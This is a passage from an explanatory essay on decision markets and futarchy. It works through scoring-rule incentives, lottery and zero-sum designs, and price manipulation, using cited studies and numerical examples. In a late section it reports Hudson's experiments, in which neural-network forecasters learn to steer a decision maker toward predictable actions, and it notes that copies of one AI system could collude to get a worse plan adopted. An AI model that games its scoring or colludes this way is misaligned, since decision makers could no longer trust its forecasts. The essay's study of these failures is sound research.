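2(*q* − *p*)² − 2(*q* − *r*)².

Correcting the solar forecast is therefore worth 2 × (1/3)², or 2/9, but only if the company invests in solar. If she is honest, the company invests in wind, and she has not improved the wind forecast. So she also reports that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then chooses solar, nobody tests her claim about wind, and she expects to earn 2/9. The company has a one in three chance of a profit, when wind would have given it a two in five chance.

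The trader's gain can be tiny compared with the harm. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B 80 percent, while an expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80. She can get A hired by raising A's forecast to 70 and pushing B's below that. Under the same quadratic rule, she expects to earn only 0.02 for correcting A's forecast, but the manager's chance of an on-time project falls by ten percentage points.

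Lowering the forecast for the better option is risky if someone else can still trade. Suppose another trader puts the wind forecast back to 2/5. The company then invests in wind, so the first trader's bet against wind stands, and she expects to lose 2 × (2/5)², or 0.32. The other trader expects to gain the same amount, which is a good reason to make the correction. The first trader could reduce her risk by lowering wind only to 33 percent, just under solar. She would then expect to lose only about 0.01 if someone corrected the forecast, and whoever corrected it would expect to gain only that much.

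### Pushing the worse plan to the top

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a trader lies by raising the price of the worse plan. Plan A trades at 0.80 and plan B at 0.20, and the decision maker chooses the plan with the higher price. The last trader knows that the true chances of success are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B.

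Suppose the market uses a variant of the quadratic rule in which a forecast of *r* scores *r* − *r*²/2 if the plan succeeds and −*r*²/2 if it fails. If the trader honestly raises B to 0.75, the decision maker still adopts A, and she earns nothing. If she raises B to 0.81, the decision maker adopts B, and she expects to earn

½(0.75 − 0.20)² − ½(0.75 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.15.

She buys B contracts as the price rises from 20 cents to 81 cents. She expects to lose money on those that cost her more than 75 cents, but if she didn't buy them, the decision maker would adopt A and refund all her B contracts, including the cheap ones.

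This weakens one defence of futarchy against Dynomight's coin example, which was that no trader would push a price past the deciding point against her own estimate. That is true of a trader who starts buying just below the deciding point, but one who has already bought at low prices can accept a small loss on the last few contracts to keep the others from being cancelled. Such underpriced contracts are likely to exist, since traders have little reason to study a plan that seems unlikely to go ahead.

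Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, point out that the trader gets her money back if the decision maker adopts A despite her lie, and expects a profit if he adopts B. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by returning B to 0.75, because the decision maker would then adopt A, whose price was already right. Chen and Kash conclude that the market may get stuck at the wrong prices.

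The wrong choice can still be corrected. The later trader could lower B to 0.75 and A to just below that, which keeps B ahead and earns her about 0.002. Plan A would then be priced too low, and a third trader could earn about 0.001 by raising it back to 0.80, which would also restore the right choice. But these rewards are around a hundredth of what the first trader earned by lying, and may not be worth anyone's time.

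### What no payment formula can do

Othman and Sandholm proved that a better scoring rule can't solve this problem if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice when given the same forecasts. With such a rule, no payment formula gives a forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every option.

Chen and colleagues prove a closely related result by the same reasoning as Dynomight's theorem about cancelled bets. If two forecasters disagree only about a plan that the decision maker is certain to reject, they expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment formula can make honesty the only best choice for both. Chen and colleagues' *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* extends the result to every decision market in which some forecasts would leave an option with no chance of being tried, such as one that chooses by lottery between the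 two best of five plans.

A board might settle for knowing which plan is best and how good that plan is, and tolerate careless forecasts for the others. Othman and Sandholm call a payment formula *quasi-strictly proper* if it meets roughly this lower standard. Under such a formula, honesty is among the forecaster's best strategies, and any false forecast for the plan that the board adopts costs her money.

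Under the highest-price rule, no symmetric formula meets even this standard. A formula is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, as the usual quadratic and logarithmic rules do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm. One plan has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent, and the organiser pays a single expert the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports both chances honestly, the organiser tries the better plan, and she expects a score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If she instead reports 20 percent for the better plan, and the true 25 percent for the worse one, the organiser tries the worse plan, and she expects −0.56. Her expected score is higher with the worse plan because its outcome is easier to predict.

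The same thing happens with any strictly proper symmetric formula, because an honest forecaster expects to earn the least when her forecast is 50 percent, and the same amount at 25 percent as at 75. Her expected pay therefore can't rise steadily with the quality of the plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a more extreme case, in which the best plan is equally likely to lead to any of several outcomes and a bad plan is certain to lead to one bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecaster would expect a quadratic score of 0.1 for the best plan and 1 for the bad one.

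The asymmetric formula from the example with plans A and B works for a single expert. An honest forecaster who gives a plan a chance *q* of success expects to earn *q*²/2, which is 0.125 for the 50 percent plan and 0.031 for the 25 percent plan, so she wants the organiser to adopt the better plan. But the organiser has to write its preferences into the formula, and Hudson notes that people find it hard to specify their values over all outcomes.

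Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if a decision maker always follows the expert's recommendation, a formula that rewards good recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended plan's expected utility. OldTek's board could pay for an accurate estimate of the expected share price, if that is what it wants to maximize, but it couldn't also pay for an accurate estimate of the chance of bankruptcy. The extra payment would tempt the expert to recommend a plan whose chance of bankruptcy was easy to predict.

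The decision rule can also give a forecaster reason to misreport. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes Othman and Sandholm's results as showing that this happens under any rule that violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that the choice between two plans not depend on the forecast for a third. If it did, the forecaster could change the choice by lying about the third plan, and nobody would test the lie because that plan would not be carried out.

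Chen and Kash report a related requirement, that a deterministic rule must switch from one plan to another only where their forecasts are equal. Cautious rules such as Hanson's break this requirement because they demand a clear lead before anything changes. Suppose a charter keeps the present plan unless a new one leads by ten points. An expert believes that the new plan has a 60 percent chance of success and the present one 55 percent. If she is honest, the present plan stays and she expects to earn 0.55²/2, or about 0.15. If she reports 49 percent for the present plan, the new one goes ahead and she expects to earn 0.18. Her lie leads to the better plan, but it defeats the caution intended by the ten-point margin.

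Even the asymmetric formula fails once several people trade. With a single expert, it pays most for the plan with the best chance of success. But a market subtracts the score of the previous forecast, so a trader may earn most from the plan that others have priced least accurately, as in the example with plans A and B. Othman and Sandholm prove that every automated market maker of this kind has the same weakness under the highest-price rule.

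The reason is clearest when two plans are almost equally good. Suppose plan A trades at its true value of 0.80, while plan B is worth 0.799 but trades far lower. If a trader raises B to 0.801, just above A, she overstates its value so slightly that the error costs her almost nothing under any smooth scoring rule. She still collects the reward for correcting a price that was much too low. The theorem guarantees that some such combination of prices and beliefs exists for every market maker, but it does not show how often a real market would be in that position.

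### How much a trader can gain

With Hanson's logarithmic market maker, there is no limit to what a trader may gain by lying. If she believes plan B's chance is *q* and moves its price from *p* to *r*, her expected profit when the decision maker adopts B is

*b* × [ *q* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) ].

As *p* approaches zero, ln(*r*/*p*) grows without limit. The table uses Othman and Sandholm's values of 0.75 for *q* and 0.81 for *r*, with *b* at 10,000.

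| Price of plan B before the lie | Expected profit from the lie |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | $6,900 |
| $0.01 | $28,800 |
| $0.0001 | $63,300 |

The sponsor's loss is still capped, at $6,931 if B's market opened at 50 cents. The rest of the money comes from the traders who had pushed the price down.

Othman and Sandholm therefore looked for market makers that keep this profit as small as possible. Chen and Kash note that this reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't eliminate it. Under the asymmetric quadratic formula, for example, the gain can't exceed 0.5, and it approaches that only if plan B is almost certain to succeed but trades near zero. Pushing B's price above A's is profitable only if B's true value is closer to A's price than to B's old price, so a trader couldn't profit by pushing a nearly correct price a long way up.

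A cap on the trader's profit can help if a deterrent such as a trading fee or the risk of exposure could outweigh the gain from lying. But it doesn't limit the harm, and a trader may do considerable harm for very little money, as in the hiring example. The sponsor could also shrink the gain by paying less for every forecast, but that would reduce the reward for honest research in the same proportion.

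### Contracts without refunds

Othman and Sandholm examined two designs that avoid cancelled trades, which are where the problem starts. One uses joint contracts like those in Hanson's 1996 proposal. Each contract pays $1 if a particular combination of plan and result occurs, and the ratios of these contracts' prices give the conditional forecasts.

This design lets traders bet on the decision itself, which is its weakness. Suppose a logarithmic market maker with *b* set to 10,000 quotes the prices in the table, and the decision maker will adopt the plan with the higher conditional forecast. Plan A's forecast is 0.54/0.90, or 60 percent, and plan B's is 0.05/0.10, or 50 percent. The last trader, who may know nothing about either plan, buys contracts on both success and failure under plan B, with a few more on success.

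| Contract pays $1 if | Price before | Price after | Her profit if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead and succeeds | $0.54 | $0.006 | −$45,000 |
| A goes ahead and fails | $0.36 | $0.004 | −$45,000 |
| B goes ahead and succeeds | $0.05 | $0.604 | $24,900 |
| B goes ahead and fails | $0.05 | $0.386 | $20,400 |

Plan B's forecast is now 61 percent, so the decision maker adopts it, and the trader makes more than $20,000 whether B succeeds or fails. She could have done the same with any plan that was initially unlikely to be chosen. In a conditional market she had to know about a mistake in the prices, but here she only has to trade last. If somebody else trades after her and makes A's forecast the highest again, she loses $45,000.

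In *A Simple Decision Market Model*, Grainger, Sun and colleagues later built a decision market from joint contracts that, in their model, always selects the best option. They avoid the last-round problem by assuming that no trader behaves strategically, which they compare to leaving air resistance out of the law of gravity. The comparison understates how much the assumption matters in a market that controls a decision, because strategic trading is what makes the design fail.

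The other design has a single unconditional contract, which pays $1 if the project succeeds, whichever plan the decision maker adopts. This removes both the refunds and the bets on the decision. But one price can't rank two plans, so the decision maker has to learn some other way which plan the traders favour. Buyers of the contract want the best plan to go ahead, while sellers want the worst. Someone who sells 1,000 contracts at $0.80 and then talks the decision maker into a plan with a 20 percent chance of success can expect to make $600. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly find that when experts hold shares in a project, the rules must prevent them from selling short, which would let them profit from the project's failure.

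### The last trader

Most of these arguments about markets concern the last trader, or one who acts as if she were last. An earlier trader has to guess what the final prices will be. Chen and Kash consider one who believes the final prices will be accurate whatever she reports. She doesn't expect to influence the decision, so under an ordinary proper scoring rule she has no reason to lie. But in Othman and Sandholm's example she also has no reason to correct plan B's price, because she expects the decision maker to adopt plan A and refund her trades on B.

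The market is also less likely to get stuck when traders disagree. If the prices of plans A and B are 0.80 and 0.81, and a new trader thinks they should be 0.79 and 0.74, she can expect to gain by correcting at least one of them. Which one she corrects depends on which plan she thinks will go ahead.

The proofs also assume that the last trader can move prices as far as she likes. An automated market maker will always sell to her if she has enough cash. Without one, she would need to find people willing to sell her plan B at every price from 20 cents to 81. People who bought plan A when it was cheap might also oppose her. They would lose their profits if the decision maker rejected A, so they would have reason to spend some money to keep its price above B's. This contest could protect the better plan, but only because traders happened to have more money at stake on it.

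A clear decision date and a short measuring period, which Hanson proposes as remedies for decision selection bias, also let traders know when they can push a price too late for anyone to respond. If the organiser averaged prices over two weeks, a trader would have to keep plan B's price above plan A's for much of that time, while others could profit by trading against her. But the longer period would bring back the bias from late news.

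## Designs that reward honest forecasts, and their costs

The trader who misled the company about wind power took little risk, because the company then invested in solar and never tested her forecast for wind. In 2011 Chen and colleagues showed that a market can reward honesty about every option if each option has some chance of being chosen. Later designs don't leave the decision to chance, but they depend on other conditions that may be just as hard to meet.

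### A lottery with known odds

In Chen and colleagues' design, the decision maker chooses by lottery. The odds may lean heavily towards the option with the best forecast, as long as no option's chance is zero. He then divides each payment by the chance of the option that the lottery picked. If that chance was *d*, and a proper scoring rule would ordinarily pay a trader *s*, she receives

*s* / *d*.

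Before the lottery, each forecast is worth *d* × (*s* / *d*) = *s* to the forecaster. She expects the same total as if every option had its own prediction market and all of them settled. She can't gain by changing the decision, so she does best to report what she believes.

Suppose the company invests in the option with the higher forecast with 99 percent probability and in the other option with 1 percent probability. Each point of the quadratic score is worth $1,000. As before, the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports that belief, wind will have the higher forecast.

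| What happens | Chance, as she sees it | Honest trader's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company invests in wind | 99% | $0 |
| Company invests in solar and makes a loss | 0.67% | Receives $66,667 |
| Company invests in solar and makes a profit | 0.33% | Owes $66,667 |

She earns $222 on average, which she could previously earn only by lying. If she also reports that wind has no chance of a profit, she still expects $222 for her solar forecast. But there is now a 1 percent chance that the company invests in wind anyway, in which case she would owe $32,000 on average, so the lie costs her an expected $320.

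Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions he is likely to mark, they neglect the others. If he might mark any question, and divides the score by the chance of picking that question, they have reason to work on every question.

The guarantee still covers only one report at a time. If what traders know about each option is independent of what they know about the others, results about ordinary prediction markets also apply here, and prices eventually reflect everything the traders know. Chen and colleagues do not resolve what happens when knowledge about one option is relevant to another.

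The scaled payments can also remove decision selection bias. In the OldTek example, the directors had seen sales figures that traders hadn't, and the prices wrongly favoured keeping the chief executive. Suppose the board now dismisses him with a 99 percent chance if sales are poor and a 1 percent chance if they are good. A contract that settles in the unlikely case counts 100 times, to offset how rarely that happens. The contract prices then equal the correct causal estimates, which are $62.50 for dismissal (the plain average of $60 and $65) and $60 for retention.

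Without the scaling, the prices would be $60.05 and $69.80, so the lottery would hardly help. Likewise, if a coin flip settled 5 percent of decisions, the bronze bull's chance of approval in good times would fall only from 70 to 69 percent, and it would still win. The correction therefore depends on the decision maker publishing the true odds he used.

### What the lottery costs

If the solar market opens at 50 percent, the company would owe at most $500 in an ordinary market. With a 1 percent chance of investing in solar, it could owe $50,000. On average it would owe much less, at most $1,000 for both markets, but it must be able to pay the full $50,000.

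A fixed budget therefore limits how small a chance can be. In the formula that Chen and colleagues gave in 2011, the smallest affordable chance for an option is

(most the sponsor could owe on that option before scaling) / (budget).

If the budget is $20,000 and solar's final forecast could be anything, solar must have at least a 2.5 percent chance of being chosen. If the final forecast turns out to be 1/3, the company can owe at most $278 before scaling, so a 1.4 percent chance is enough. The decision maker gives each option its minimum chance and the favourite the rest. He can set these odds after trading closes, because traders only have to trust that every option will have some chance.

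The other cost is that he sometimes adopts a plan he knows to be worse. If a profit is worth $10 million, a 1 percent chance of choosing solar over wind costs the company about $6,700 on average. That is tolerable, but a 1 percent chance of adopting a plan that would destroy a $1 billion company costs $10 million on average. Halving the chance halves this cost but doubles the largest payment. With fifty plans and a 1 percent chance for each of the less promising ones, the company would pass over its favourite almost half the time.

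Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who hires the slower of two developers because of a lottery is "simply not credible". If traders expect him to ignore a draw that selects the slower developer, they will trade as if that developer's market will never settle, and the incentive to lie returns. Hudson adds that calculating the payments requires the exact probability of choosing each option, which a human decision maker may not know.

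### Contracts that pay a multiple

Under Chen and colleagues' formula, traders may also owe large sums. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) replace the scores with contracts that traders pay for in advance. A contract on a plan with a 1 percent chance of being chosen pays $100 if the plan goes ahead and succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Buyers get no refund if the decision maker rejects the plan, but they cannot lose more than they paid.

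In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, a logarithmic market maker opens with a 50 percent chance of success for each of two plans, and a trader moves the first to 88 percent and the second to 27 percent. If the first plan has a 1 percent chance of adoption and each unit of the score is worth $1,000, their formulas give these worst losses.

| | Trader | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, settled afterwards | $143,400 | $56,600 |
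| Contracts, paid for in advance | $2,100 | $197,900 |

The contracts protect traders at the sponsor's expense, and the sponsor's loss no longer has a limit. Someone who buys equal numbers of success and failure contracts on a plan leaves its forecast unchanged but holds, in effect, a lottery ticket that costs $1 and has a 1 percent chance of paying $100. Traders can buy any number of these tickets, so no deposit is certain to cover the payout. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers take the other side of the lottery for a fee.

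### Settling one market in a thousand

In 2022, Dynomight described a variant that makes only a few decisions at random. The decision maker rolls a twenty-sided die. On a 20, the bets stand and he chooses by coin flip. On any other number, he refunds everyone and decides as he likes, using the prices if he wishes. Bets stand only when the choice is random, so the prices should reflect what each option would cause. He can also keep his reasons private, because bets are refunded whenever he decides based on them.

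*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes cancelling the bets 99.9 percent of the time and choosing an option at random the rest of the time. Commenters added that the random choice could give terrible options less weight, as long as prices don't affect the weights. They also noted that a company can't use the method to forecast the effects of a lawsuit from Apple, because it can't make Apple sue at random.

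The random choice doesn't have to impose a policy on anyone who would otherwise have avoided it. Dynomight suggests that a research funder collect a hundred proposals for expensive trials and open a market on the result of each. The funder would run a random 5 percent of them, pay the successful forecasters, and use the market prices for the other proposals to choose further trials. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that stand only if the vote is nearly tied, when chance largely decides the winner. But Dynomight points out that a close result can have effects of its own, such as riots.

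Rare settlement makes it expensive to correct a price. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, a trader knows it is worth 60, and the bets have a 1 percent chance of standing. If she deposits the full 50 cents, she expects to gain a tenth of a cent. Locking the money up for a month at 5 percent annual interest costs her a fifth of a cent, so she leaves the price alone. Correcting the price would be worthwhile only if the error exceeded about 20 cents. Larger stakes don't help, because the lost interest grows in proportion to her expected profit.

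Supporters of the scheme answer by proposing lottery collateral, in which a provider sells claims that each pay $1 if the bets stand and nothing otherwise. If the bets have a 1 percent chance of standing, a claim should cost about one cent, so the trader can back her purchase with half a cent's worth of claims. She then expects to make 20 percent on her outlay, as she would in a market that always settled. Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts do the same in one step, since a 50-cent contract that pays $100 costs half a cent per dollar of payout.

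Someone must still fund the $1 payout. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and announcing that only one, chosen at random, will be settled. For each market, a provider could then sell a claim that pays $1 if that market is chosen. At a tenth of a cent per claim, the provider would collect $1 in total and owe $1.

The arithmetic is less favourable if each market has its own lottery. According to the post, a sponsor would need to offer a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 million subsidy to match an ordinary subsidy of $10,000, and an insurer might provide it for $10,010. A defender of the scheme imagines an insurer with a million such clients. It would pay out about $10 billion, but the total would typically vary by around $300 million either way, and the extra $10 per client would bring in only $10 million. A fee of about $10,600 would cover the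 claims roughly 97 percent of the time. That fee is still cheap, but nobody runs a million markets of this kind.

Cheap collateral also leaves the trader with very irregular earnings. If she makes one bet every working day, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of standing, there is a 78 percent chance that none will stand in a given year. A firm with thousands of bets could tolerate this, but an engineer who knows a lot about one plan could not, and she would probably want more than the fair multiple. Rare settlement also helps anyone who bets to sway a decision, since he, like the trader, rarely has to pay for his bets.

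### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

Bets can settle on something other than the outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, a company must choose between two product lines. The decision maker and the advisers each have a private signal of whether one of the products will succeed, and each signal is right two times in three. The advisers take turns forecasting the decision maker's signal about each product, and she pays them by comparing their forecasts with it. The payments don't depend on her choice, so she can always pick the product that looks better.

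Suppose one adviser has a good sign for the first product and another has a good sign for the second. A good sign raises the chance that a product will succeed from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance that another sign for it will be good from 1/2 to 5/9. The advisers report 5/9 for each product. If the decision maker's own sign for the first product is bad, she chooses the second. The first adviser then loses money, although honesty was still his best strategy on average.

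The incentive is much weaker than in a market on the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, moving a forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 earns only a ninth as much as moving it from 1/2 to 2/3, though both reveal the same information. Advisers also earn nothing for knowledge that is unrelated to the decision maker's sign. If everyone is mistaken about a ten-year plan in the same way, a sign available today will reflect that mistake.

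A decision maker with no signal of her own could recruit one adviser for a share of the profit and ask the others to forecast that adviser's signal. She could also compare two advisers' reports over several similar tasks and penalize them for agreeing blindly. Both designs fail if the advisers collude, and both assume that the advisers' signals are related only through the truth.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three learning programs as advisers. After about 5 million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that had access to every sign. But the simulated decision maker also used those rounds to learn how forecasts related to success. A board that faces a decision only once would have to know that relationship beforehand.

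### Giving one expert a stake

The decision maker can also avoid the lottery by asking one expert only which option to take. Chen and colleagues (2014) consider a company that offers the expert a percentage of its profit. She then wants the larger profit too, so the company can always follow her advice. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment exists whenever the decision maker maximises an expected value. No such payment exists for someone who would rather toss a coin between two candidates than appoint either, because no payment can make the expert prefer the coin toss to both appointments.

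Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the expert can also reveal how good the best option is if she buys her stake at a rising price. Suppose OldTek's expert expects a share price of $62.50 if the board dismisses the chief executive and $60 if it keeps him. The board offers her contracts that pay the final share price. The first costs $50, and each one after that costs 10 cents more than the last. If the board will dismiss him, she buys about 125 contracts, stopping when the price reaches $62.50, and expects a profit of about $780. If it will keep him, she buys about 100 and expects a profit of about $500. She therefore recommends dismissal, and the board can infer from the number of contracts she buys what share price to expect.

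If the starting price is $50 and neither decision would bring the share price that high, she buys nothing and has no reason to recommend the better decision. A lower starting price prevents this, but the board then pays her more for telling it what it already knew.

This design also works when directors have private information. The expert gives a recommendation for each thing the directors might have seen, such as dismissal if sales are poor and retention if sales are good. The board follows the recommendation that matches what it has seen, so the expert doesn't need to know the sales figures.

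The board learns little else, because paying her for any other detail, such as the chance of bankruptcy, would distort her recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from extreme cases, her pay must be the same for any two outcomes that the decision maker values equally. If OldTek's board cares only about the share price, she has no reason to mention that the price will reach $62.50 because the company will lose half its staff.

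If the board cares about the staff, it must put a number on their welfare before the adviser gives her advice. A company can often use its share price, but a city choosing between a school and a road has no such figure. Hudson also warns that a plan could change what the decision maker values, or his ability to report those values honestly. Futarchy already requires a single measure of success, so the need to choose one adds no new burden there. It is a greater burden on a board that wants separate forecasts of profit, safety and jobs and would rather weigh them itself.

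Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine advice from several experts. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's method, each expert reports her evidence and says what she would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might have. The decision maker looks up each expert's recommendation for the evidence the others reported, then takes a majority vote. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by lying if the rest are honest. But the experts must start from the same beliefs and foresee everything the others might know.

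It is also hard to pay experts according to their contribution, as a market does. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, an expert must earn the same for two pieces of evidence that lead to the same expected result, even if one reverses the decision and the other changes nothing. They suggest that the decision maker instead give larger stakes to experts whose information he expects to be more useful.

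### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson has AI forecasters in mind and wants to avoid both the lottery and the need to write down human values as a number. Two or more forecasters each report on every plan. Once the decision maker has adopted a plan and seen the result, each forecaster receives

(her own score for that plan) − (the average score of the others).

A zero-sum design rewards forecasters according to the differences between their scores under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and these rewards always add up to zero. If a plan is easy to predict, everyone's score rises equally and the differences stay the same, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision towards it.

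The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each plan, then adopts the plan that looks best. In the earlier example, one plan had a 50 percent chance of success and the other had 25 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, a single expert did better by understating the first plan's chance as 20 percent. If one of two forecasters does this, the other's honest forecast of 50 percent still gets the better plan adopted. The dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.22, and the honest one expects to gain the same amount. If both lie, the worse plan is adopted and both score zero, but either could expect to gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast.

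Exaggeration also fails. If one forecaster reports a 60 percent chance for the worse plan, the decision maker adopts that plan, and the other forecaster, who reported the true 25 percent, expects to gain 0.25.

Hudson's proof generalises these cases. Any forecaster can guarantee at least zero by matching the others, and the scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly zero. If someone exaggerated a plan's prospects enough to get it adopted, or understated those of the best plan, another forecaster could expect more than zero by telling the truth. Neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, so the decision maker always gets the best plan and an honest forecast for it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring can do this.

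Forecasts for the rejected plans may still be wrong. A rule that always adopts a plan the forecasters disagree about would make them honest about every plan, but slight noise in the forecasts would make the choice random. A better remedy is a lottery restricted to plans the decision maker would be willing to try, which makes the forecasters honest about all of those plans without requiring the decision maker to risk a disastrous one.

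The method can also search a long list of plans. The decision maker splits the list in half, requests forecasts for each half, keeps the half with the better forecast, and repeats. Searching a million plans takes about twenty rounds.

Hudson tested the scoring on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded a network for influencing which action the decision maker took. With ordinary scoring, the network became very accurate about the chosen actions because it steered the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results kept improving.

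In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and trained them with zero-sum scoring, which reduced the steering. Steering fell most when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network, made by switching off random parts of it. Training a network against an exact copy of itself reduced steering about as much as training that no longer rewarded influence.

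That last result follows almost directly from the formula, because two identical forecasts always score the same whatever the decision maker does. Switching off parts of a network adds noise to its forecasts but doesn't give one version evidence the other lacks. The experiments therefore provide little information about forecasters who know different things.

The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true chances. If one is mistaken, the decision maker can choose the worse investment. Suppose one forecaster knows that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5, while the other mistakenly gives solar 2/3. The optimistic decision maker invests in solar even though both forecasters were honest. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help, since solar still leads at 1/2.

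Averaging can also bring back the incentive to lie. If the mistaken forecaster gives solar 45 percent, the honest average for solar is about 39 percent, and the company would choose wind, which averages 40. The better-informed forecaster can then lower her wind forecast to 37 percent, so that the company invests in solar and she profits from her rival's mistake. Hudson calls unequal information the main unsolved theoretical problem. It matters for the design because two equally informed forecasters earn only whatever fixed fee the decision maker adds. To earn more from research, a forecaster has to know something her rival doesn't, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

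Forecasters can also collude. If two of them lie in the same way, both score zero, which is also what they expect from honesty. Each could gain by betraying the other, unless they share their earnings, as two copies of one AI system might. If they also prefer the worse plan, they can get it adopted without lowering their expected scores.

The table compares the designs on the assumption that no forecaster has an outside interest in the decision.

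| Design | What the decision maker must do | What the forecasters must be like | What they have reason to report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over all plans | Sometimes adopt a bad plan; keep funds for rare, very large payments | Trust the odds; tolerate irregular earnings | Forecasts for every plan |
| Rare settlement | Choose at random in a small share of cases | Have cheap collateral and many markets to trade in | Forecasts for every plan in the random draw |
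| Proxy forecasts | Obtain a private signal that tracks the outcome | Have independent signals; do not collude | Forecasts of the signal |
| Stake for one expert | Express all goals as one number; follow the advice | Know enough to compare the plans | The best plan and its expected value |
| Zero-sum scoring | Follow a fixed rule for combining forecasts | Know the same things; do not collude | The forecast for the adopted plan |

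## Manipulation by people with a stake in the decision

The scoring designs above give people a reason to be honest only if they care about nothing but their pay. OldTek's chief executive also cares about his job, and may be willing to lose money on trades that help him keep it. A contractor bidding for public work and an official whose department a plan would close are in the same position.

Hanson argues that people who try to manipulate a market make it more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he answered a blogger who feared that coal and oil companies would distort any market on climate change. A company that trades only to move the price should lose money, on average, to people who know what the contract is worth. If those people expect to win that money, more of them will trade and they will study the question harder.

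### When a manipulator improves the price

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a model by the economist Albert Kyle in which an informed trader trades alongside people who trade at random, and a market maker sets the price without knowing who placed which order. If the random trading doubles, the informed trader can trade twice as much without revealing more of what she knows. Her expected profit doubles, and the price stays as accurate as before. But if she has to pay for her information, the larger profit justifies more research, and the price becomes more accurate.

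Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the price and his target. Other traders know his target only roughly. Suppose they expect him to push the price down by $3 and bid it up by the same amount. If he pushes it down by $5, the price ends $2 too low, and if he pushes it down by $1, it ends $2 too high. The expected part of his target therefore has no effect on the price, and the unpredictable part works like random trading. Hanson accepts that a trade can mislead people who underestimate how much the trader wants to move the price. He claims only that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average.

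The model has a single manipulator, and everyone knows how strongly he wants to move the price. Traders are indifferent to risk, pay no trading costs and never run out of money. The last assumption matters most when the manipulator is rich. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limit each trader's position, such as PredictIt, which sets the cap at $3,500. Without such limits, a wealthy trader may be able to hold a price away from its true value for some time.

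It also matters whether other traders can recognise a manipulator. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who wants the highest possible price and doesn't care how much money he loses. His best strategy is to trade as if he had received very good news, and to vary which good news he pretends to have. They propose limiting how far a trade can move the price. Chen, Gao and colleagues found that when a trader might have a large stake outside the market, and the others can't tell whether she does, they can no longer rely on her trades to reveal what she knows. Laboratory tests have both supported and contradicted Hanson's prediction.

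### What refunds do to the subsidy

In an ordinary prediction market, a manipulator's bad bets lose money whether or not he fools anyone, but a conditional market cancels them if its condition isn't met. Suppose the accurate prices at OldTek are $62.50 for dismissal and $60 for retention, and the board follows the highest-price rule. The chief executive sells dismissal contracts until their price falls to $59. A better-informed trader buys 1,000 of them and expects to gain $3,500 if the board dismisses him. But if the chief executive holds the price below $60 until the close, the board keeps him and the exchange cancels every dismissal trade. He loses no money on the manipulation, and the trader gets her $59,000 back but earns nothing for her research.

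He could instead buy retention contracts until their price reached $63. If that worked, his trades would stand, and he would lose about $3 on each contract he bought at the top price. If it failed, he would get a refund. Hanson's argument fits this case better, because the people who sold to him would profit if he succeeded. A chief executive who is confident of outspending everyone else would therefore do better to manipulate the dismissal price, because succeeding there would cost him nothing.

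The chief executive's motive also differs from that of the manipulator in Hanson and Oprea's model, who gains a little from every small movement of the price towards his target. The chief executive's whole gain comes when the retention price overtakes the dismissal price, so he can concentrate his money on the last few cents of the gap.

### The cost of holding a price

The August 2026 post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* on ethresear.ch, a forum for research on the Ethereum blockchain, works out what such an attack would cost. It considers an organisation that has a common treasury and issues tokens, which people trade much like shares. One conditional market forecasts the token's value if a proposal passes, and another forecasts its value if the proposal fails. The proposal passes if the token's price in the first market is at least 2 percent higher than in the second.

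A proposer asks the treasury to pay $1 million to his own consulting company for work that nobody needs. Tokens would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get it through, he has to keep the first price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who will sell there. He overpays by $0.04 per token, so the attack stops being profitable once sceptics have sold him

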